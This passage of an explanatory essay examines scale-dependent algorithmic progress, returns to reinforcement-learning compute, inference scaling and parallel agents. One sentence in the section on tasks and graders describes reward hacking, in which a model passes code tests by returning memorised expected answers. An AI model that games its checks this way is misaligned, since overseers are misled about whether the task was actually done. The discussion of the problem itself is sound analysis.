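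Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main kind of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a running memory, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. At this small scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. For improvements they couldn't test, they used rough estimates from other papers: 3 times for better data, 1.6 times for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Multiplied together, these four gains come to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

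Part of the gap may exist because the original estimate is too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite a note by Parker Whitfill arguing that the statistical method behind such estimates may overstate progress about tenfold. But they themselves attribute the gap to methods that save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

### Methods that save more at larger budgets

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. The reducible loss fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for the transformers, where C is compute. To match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. Most other improvements don't give an advantage that grows with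 compute in this way. A transformer with four modern parts removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's 0.093.

The switch from Kaplan and colleagues' division of compute to Chinchilla's is an even clearer example. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute a developer saves by switching, which gives these results.

| Compute under the older advice (FLOP) | Saving from switching |
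|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 times |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 times |
| 10²² | 3.4 times |
| 10²³ | 7.3 times |
| 10²⁴ | 18 times |

A team with 10¹⁹ FLOP would gain almost nothing from the better advice, while one with 10²⁴ FLOP could get the same result with about a twentieth of the compute. The estimates of the larger savings are probably too high, because the formula uses the faulty published Chinchilla coefficients. It is also unclear how many developers followed the older advice.

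Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better division of compute for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. They attribute 88% of the gain to the first two changes, which depend on scale, because those changes account for 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings in the total.

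The 3,360-fold total is much less certain than the conclusion that scale mattered. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so they extended the curves to about 65,000 times more compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860 times. The two changes still account for most of the gain across this range. But poor tuning could have made the LSTMs look worse than they were. The researchers searched for a good learning rate for each design but took most of the LSTM's other settings from earlier work, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

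Other methods may depend on scale too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers on mixture-of-experts models. One estimates that these models reduce the compute needed by a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both papers the saving grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant factor of 2. Forethought also cites a paper reporting that removing low-quality training text helps small training runs but harms sufficiently large ones.

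### Dividing the credit between compute and methods

The 2024 study concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, while better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 22,000. In powers of ten, these gains are 7 and 4.3, so compute accounts for 62% of the total.

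However, much of the saving from better methods depended on the extra compute. Forethought, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, reports a 21,400-fold saving from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the saving would have been 155-fold, almost all of it from the transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas. In the first, capability is the quality of the methods multiplied by the amount of compute. The second is a deliberately extreme case in which methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. In that case, capability is the amount of compute multiplied by either the quality of the methods or the amount of compute, whichever is smaller. The table starts with methods and compute both at 10.

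| Change | Methods × compute | Smaller of the two × compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Double the methods | 200 | 100 |
| Double the compute | 200 | 200 |
| Double both | 400 | 400 |

With the simple product, better methods and extra compute each double capability, so they get equal credit. With the other formula, better methods add nothing until compute grows, and then they double capability. The share of the total gain we credit to methods then depends on which change we count first, and we can't settle the order from the data. Economists call such inputs complements. A company that stops investing in either compute or new ideas gets less from the other.

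The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods but more and more compute. These methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but compared with ordinary transformers they stay twice as efficient throughout, with no improvement over time. For someone deciding whether to fund research today, the relevant comparison is with the best method already available, and progress measured that way may be much slower than a comparison with 2012 suggests.

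This also weakens the breakdowns in the previous section. Mertens and colleagues assumed that shared methods gave small and large models the same gain. The 2025 study made a similar assumption, although Ho and colleagues say that progress might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. They didn't have enough data to check.

### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own methods so fast that progress accelerates without more chips. That acceleration would be harder to achieve if better methods need more compute to produce gains.

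Cunningham and colleagues work out when such an acceleration would sustain itself. They multiply the effect of research effort on methods, the effect of better methods on models, and the effect of better models on research effort. Progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. They calculate that each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for this to happen. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain works out at only 9% per point.

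The 15% threshold depends on a regression across many models, in which ten times the effective compute added about 15 ECI points. The comparison within Llama generations gave only 9 to 11 points, which would raise the threshold to between 21% and 26%.

The calculation also assumes that a better method helps as much as the equivalent compute, which would be false if the method's benefit depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues have shown this dependence conclusively, which seems too strong for a result from such small models. They also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing, and would look for different ones if it stopped growing. DeepSeek's releases offer some support for this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek, working with limited hardware, used methods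 that reached frontier performance without frontier compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale-dependence makes an acceleration on fixed compute less likely, but thinks the effect is small. He argues that AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, so compute has little time to grow between measurements. His hypothetical example uses a longer gap of one year. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company could test the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the reduction is a factor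 of 2.5.

This correction is far smaller than the one for a comparison that starts in 2012. But going from 3.3 to 2.5 still lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which could matter if the true rate is close to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the rate is close to that threshold. The acceleration occurs in 49% of its simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether it occurs. Davidson also relies on a guess about what companies measure, and he asks them to publish the data.

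Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report that found faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration in late 2025. METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But compute was still growing, so this doesn't show that progress would continue if Anthropic stopped adding it.

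### Whether finding new methods takes large experiments

Measuring frequently also can't correct for compute's role in finding the methods. A team that compared the two ways of dividing compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have seen no benefit from the better one. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the largest of the nine budgets in the Chinchilla study, the same formula gives a saving of about 2.4 times, which is much easier to notice. Forethought argues that larger budgets make such methods easier to find, because even a poor first version then beats a carefully tuned older method.

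Small experiments can still reveal some of these methods. The transformer already had a clear advantage over the LSTM in tiny models. Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla result with models of at most 901 million parameters because they measured how the best model size changed with compute, instead of comparing two methods at one budget. A method that does worse in small runs and better in large ones is harder to identify. Its steeper curve might reveal it, but Lourie and colleagues' comparison of normalisation layers showed that an assumption about the floor can easily create or remove such a crossing, so a developer would need a larger run to be sure.

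Cheap experiments don't guarantee a steady supply of ideas either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each additional 1% of speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it suggests that compute alone can be a poor substitute for good ideas.

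Nobody has established how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute at a frontier developer. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a developer give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress. As a cheaper version, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

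## Returns to compute spent on reinforcement learning

The methods behind the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 gave developers a new way to spend compute. GPT-4.5 had shown how expensive another tenfold increase in pretraining was, while RL was still cheap. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have raised its total training compute by about a third. The paper also reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

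SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of gains to training done after pretraining. Some of those gains also came from longer reasoning.

### How a run works

An RL run starts with a pretrained model and tasks whose results a program can check. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 mathematics problems. In their standard set-up, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, reasoning for up to about 12,000 tokens before it writes a solution. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

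The training procedure then compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem. If right attempts score 1, wrong attempts score −1, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so the right attempts are 1.5 above average and the wrong ones are 0.5 below. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, with larger changes for larger differences. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

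Most of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts. Khatri and colleagues typically used 80 chips, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the model.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the results with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, a model achieves half of the possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times. With B = 2, it reaches 99% at ten times C_mid.

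Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) in their study. In the largest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters, fitted a curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and extrapolated it to 100,000. The model's later results followed the curve closely.

However, little was left to predict. The fitted values were A = 64.5%, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours, so the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Doubling the compute therefore added at most 3 percentage points. The choice of formula still mattered, because a power law fitted to the same first half implied a ceiling of 100%.

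The forecast was also narrow. Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the training problems fixed, and tested the model on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. They extrapolated by a factor of two, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of at least 10,000. A developer using their method also has to pay for half of a run before it can forecast the other half. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find laws that relate the returns from RL to model size, pretraining compute and the amount of RL data.

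Different set-ups have different ceilings, as the table shows. The last column follows from the fitted values.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | Midpoint in GPU-hours (C_mid) | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| The same, with longer attempts | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
| The same, with more attempts per update | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 | 40,000 |
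| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 | 16,000 |

Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 2 points of one another, so the differences in the table are probably real. Longer attempts and larger updates raised the ceiling but took four or five times as much compute to get near it. A developer who compared the settings in short runs would have picked the wrong ones. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that a better pretrained model makes RL compute more productive.

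Small engineering details can matter as much as a large budget. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which can disrupt training. In an early version of the recipe, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer. If the fit is right, no amount of compute would have closed that gap. Once they had improved the rest of the recipe, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped Scout.

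The curve describes only runs that stay stable. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Separately, some runs with small updates kept improving on the held-out problems but stagnated on other tests.

### Forecasts for other kinds of task

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, examined whether such forecasts carry over to other tests. They compared the S-curve with a simpler, log-linear formula:

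R = R₀ + B_lin × ln(C/C_ref)

C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line passes through the starting score, and B_lin is the slope. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so the formula must eventually give impossible scores above 100%. But the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis, so the two formulas are hard to tell apart over a short range.

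Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on 48,000 mathematics problems. In a second run they added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 updates of each run and then continued to 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The slopes they found imply these gains from ten times the compute:

| Test | Training on mathematics | Training on mathematics and code |
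|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 6 points | 7 points |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13 points | 22 points |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9 points | 11 points |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 3 points | 4 points |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10 points | 13 points |

The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast as training continued. The mixed run's scores flattened, so the log-linear formula overestimated them by a growing amount. Forecasts for the mathematics tests were reliable up to about twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. A developer therefore couldn't have known from the first 200 updates which formula to trust for the next 150.

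The ceiling is even harder to estimate. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the S-curve had a ceiling of 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted updates instead. The model had already reached 36.7%, so the same results could mean that the gains were almost over or that much improvement remained.

RL can also make a model worse at tasks outside its training. Training on mathematics problems raised Qwen's planning score from 54% to 66% but lowered its score on a test of using software tools from 31% to 23%. Training on the same problems raised the tool-use score of Gemma, a Google model, from 43% to 53%.

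RL often seems to make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, which is valuable to customers. On AIME 2024, RL training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but with 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%. That drop is only two problems out of 30, but Cheng and colleagues saw similar declines on several other tests. RL can also increase the share of problems a model is able to solve when the original model rarely succeeds. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

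### How much a model can learn from a score

Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but late in pretraining each new token provides only about 3 bits because the model can already predict most of the text. An RL attempt may run to 10,000 tokens and then be marked only right or wrong, which provides at most one bit. On tasks that take a million tokens, the model learns at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

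A pass-or-fail verdict provides a full bit of information on average only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it provides 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. This is one reason to stop training on easy problems. Khatri and colleagues dropped a problem once the model solved it in at least 90% of its attempts.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits, that partial credit could provide more information, and that much of what a model learns from internet text is of little use. He suspects that the shortage of information makes a model's gains narrower, so it might become very good at the tasks in its RL training but gain fewer of the unexpected abilities that came with larger pretraining runs. Cheng and colleagues' results only partly fit this suspicion, since mathematics training also improved planning.

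*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post with no new experiments, offers an explanation for how RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates despite teaching so little. It argues that nearly all the information in pretraining concerns the wording of text, most of which has no bearing on whether a task succeeds, while an RL score reflects only success. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides information at every token. The post also supports Ord's view that RL can't teach a model much from scratch. Developers therefore often train a model on examples of the desired behaviour first, so that some of its attempts succeed.

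The curve of returns to RL compute gets flatter if attempts grow longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. A fixed shortage of information doesn't explain diminishing returns. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to teach the same thing, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply on a logarithmic axis.

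### The price of the next tenfold increase

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's chart of o1's AIME results that 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. A later chart that includes o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000. Both work out to about 16 points for each tenfold increase, which is within the range of 13 to 22 points that Cheng and colleagues found on AIME 2024. Ord calculates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute, but only 100 times the compute per answer if the model reasoned for longer instead.

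Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recommends caution about the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI also notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as much as an older one for the same increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. In Cheng and colleagues' two runs, adding some coding problems changed the slope on AIME considerably, which is another reason for caution.

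Further increases in RL compute will cost more than earlier ones, even with a steeper slope, because RL is no longer a small part of training. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total if pretraining stays the same.

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
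| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that by October 2025, developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He expected that only one more tenfold increase would be cheap. Models have continued to improve since then, but without figures for RL compute, we can't tell whether that improvement supports or contradicts his prediction.

### RL's share of training compute

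Public information about RL's current share of training compute is poor. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level three months later, but were probably close. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, says that Cursor disclosed spending more compute on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than was spent on pretraining the underlying model. The article claims that frontier developers now do the same, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

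RL takes a larger share of training spending than of training compute, because chips generating a model's attempts at problems spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15–35%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation costs twice as much in RL as in pretraining, so a developer that used equal compute for the two would spend about two-thirds of its training budget on RL.

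### Tasks and graders

More compute helps only if the developer has suitable tasks. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average and makes 16 attempts at it during training, all 16 will fail about 85% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. As the model improves, the developer needs a steady supply of harder tasks.

For office work, each task also needs an environment, such as a spreadsheet or a copy of a company's sales software, where the model can act and a grader can check the result. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. Two of the main difficulties they reported were keeping quality high while making many more tasks and preventing reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job. Cheng and colleagues, for example, scored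 programs by the share of ten tests they passed. A model that found out the ten expected answers could write a program that only returned those answers, and additional training would then strengthen the cheating.

Developers pay outside companies for some of the tasks and graders used in RL. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on RL. The company profits from demand for RL data, so its view of where the industry is heading isn't neutral. Estimates of the return on RL compute usually leave out the cost of tasks and graders.

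## Returns to compute spent when a model is used

RL teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning, and that reasoning costs money each time the model runs. A user can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason longer before it answers, or by having it attempt the same task many times and keeping the best attempt. More recently, developers have had many copies of a model work in parallel as agents that run code, search the web and share their results with each other.

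### A straight line with an exponential price

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, at different amounts of inference compute. Scores rose from around 20% to around 80% as compute increased about 100 times. They followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each tenfold increase added about 30 points. If an answer cost 1 cent at 20%, it would cost 10 cents at 50% and $1 at 80%, so the second 30 points would add ten times as much to the cost as the first.

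Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaves similarly. Ord found that its scores on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote.

Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that exponentially rising compute requirements are typical of brute force, or trying the most basic approach over and over. He guesses that o1 does better than that, but he can't confirm this from OpenAI's chart because its compute axis has no numbers. He points out that a new model can reduce the compute needed for every score by the same factor without making the line any steeper. A steeper line or a higher ceiling would be better evidence of progress.

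OpenAI's next model, o3, raised the best score on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles from 32% to 88%. But nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost per puzzle, so the results didn't show how much of the gain came from a better model. In its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would have solved one for $3. Ord (2025) later noticed that the estimated cost per puzzle in the cheaper setting had risen from $20 to $200, which suggests the most expensive setting cost closer to $30,000.

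### Repeated attempts need a checker

If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. But the user also has to find the attempt that succeeded.

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that also accepts 5% of wrong answers | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
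| 100 | 99.4% | 51% | 5% |

The table shows how often the user ends up with a right answer when taking the first one the checker accepts. Without a checker, the user has to pick at random and wastes money on every attempt after the first. With the imperfect checker, the success rate levels off at 51% because wrong answers are so common. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts the 50 right ones and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones. If an attempt costs $1, a user with a perfect checker who stops at the first success pays $20 per solution on average.

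Choosing the most common answer can replace a checker if the wrong answers differ from one another. But if the model gives one wrong answer 20% of the time and the right answer much less often, the wrong answer will nearly always win a vote among 100 attempts. So repeated attempts are most useful in fields such as formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. They help less with a legal memo, which an expert may need an hour to check.

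The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. A model that averages 5% on a test might always solve the same 5% of the problems and never solve the others, in which case 100 attempts are no better than one. Most tests contain a mix of easier and harder problems. Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 10% for a quarter of the problems, 1% for another quarter, 0.1% for another and 0.01% for the last. With a perfect checker, the model solves 19% of the problems in 10 attempts, 43% in 100, 68% in 1,000 and 91% in 10,000. These results form nearly a straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis, because each tenfold increase lets the model solve most of the next-hardest quarter. Forethought reproduces results with roughly this shape from *Large Language Monkeys*, a study that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem.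 We would therefore expect a straight line even if the model learned nothing from one attempt to the next.

### Evidence from games and open problems

ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark in the ARC series, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it information and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, GPT-6 Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. The costs are totals for all the games.

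| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

These results don't follow the pattern in the o1 chart. With the Standard harness, the run with maximum effort scored highest and cost the least, probably because a model that thinks more carefully about each move needs fewer moves, and every move costs money. Preserving the reasoning helped even more. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, likely because the model didn't have to repeat its earlier reasoning.

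The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but it is weak evidence about returns to inference compute because the model changed too.

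Purpose-built systems can also be much cheaper to run than frontier models. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of a competition with strict compute limits solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a harder test, consisting of 68 conjectures chosen from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the whole proof. Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Spending the full budget on every problem would have cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution.

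Because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems and the budget in advance, their results include failures and are a better guide to the return than announcements of individual successes. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra in August 2026, including solutions to three Erdős problems. We can't calculate a success rate or a cost per solution from this list without knowing what else the model tried.

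By the end of October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, so at least some of those outside the 3% are solvable. Some of the solutions may have needed a newer model, more money or a mathematician's help, and we can't tell which from results at a single budget of $300. Running the same model at $30 and $3,000 would show how many more problems it solves with more money.

### Whether parallel agents can solve harder problems

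In a guest post on Noahpinion in October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed. A large group can finish many separate jobs sooner, but he finds that its advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly as the group grows. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents, and if the exponent is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks the best evidence on large groups shows even weaker gains, logarithmic like those in the o1 chart or worse.

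Some forecasts of AI research assume the opposite. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others in which doubling research labour speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.6. By contrast, he reports that tokens used per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This implies that experiments grew in proportion to token use raised to a power of about 0.1. However, experiments also need chips, so the figure may reflect a shortage of compute for experiments more than a limit on what the agents could contribute.

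The most striking result on the other side is OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for one agent. Nobody would have waited that long, so the extra speed may have decided whether the problem got solved at all. But Naam is right that we can't tell from the number of agents what the last 9,000 added. Finding out would require separate runs with 100 and 1,000 agents on the same problem.

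Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues for parallel agents, citing an Anthropic test in which a group of Claude agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on research tasks. This is strong evidence that a group can do better than one agent, but a group also tends to use more compute. Research tasks are also easy to divide, since each agent can look up a different part of the answer.

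A fairer test would give one agent and a group the same total number of tokens. A hundred independent attempts succeed as often in sequence as in parallel, so running them in parallel only saves time. To solve harder problems with the same compute, a group has to do something more, such as catch its members' mistakes or handle material too long for one agent to keep track of. Epoch AI expects models to get better at this once developers train them to coordinate instead of assigning each agent a fixed role. If so, Naam's curves describe agents with little training in teamwork, and he accepts that the returns may change.

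The answer will matter more as the number of agents grows. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If Naam is right, these agents will do a lot of ordinary work but add much less to the hardest research.

### Paying once or paying at every use

Developers pay for training once but pay for inference with every answer, so the better investment depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer could get the same improvement in its model's answers either by spending another $100 million on training or by letting the model reason for longer, at an extra $0.50 per answer. Longer reasoning is cheaper if the model gives fewer than 200 million answers. A popular chatbot would give more than that, so training is the better investment for it.

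Ord worries that AI progress is shifting towards recurring costs. Ord thinks RL improves models largely by letting them use longer reasoning, so customers have to pay for the gains each time they use a model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on software tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. The longer task cost about 25 times as much as the shorter one for less than three times as much work. On the longest tasks it could manage, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer, and it failed half of them.

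Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covers only a few models, and he suspects that METR's cost estimates for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that costs may be rising only because models are doing bigger jobs, just as a person charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. Ord accounts for this by dividing the cost by the length of the job, and the cost per hour still rises as each model approaches its limit. But his figures describe models at one date, so they can't show how the cost of a particular job changes as new models come out.

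In its reply of February 2026, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that many gains from RL require longer outputs, and that the first model able to do a job may be expensive to run. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

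Costs fall because a small model can learn to imitate a larger one, newer models often reason more concisely, and better chips and software lower the cost of each token. Epoch AI gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold each year, the job costs $10,000 and then $2,000. A firm that values the job at $8,000 would have to wait between 10 and 14 months for the cost to fall to that level.

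The trend may slow. Epoch AI concedes that models below some size may be too small for general work, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones are often more brittle. Such small models also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured savings may be larger than the real ones.

Epoch AI's argument is stronger for any particular job, because one that is too expensive today may be cheap in two years. Ord's concern still applies to customers who always want the newest capability, because they pay the high initial price again with each generation. Developers competing to stay at the frontier are in much the same position.

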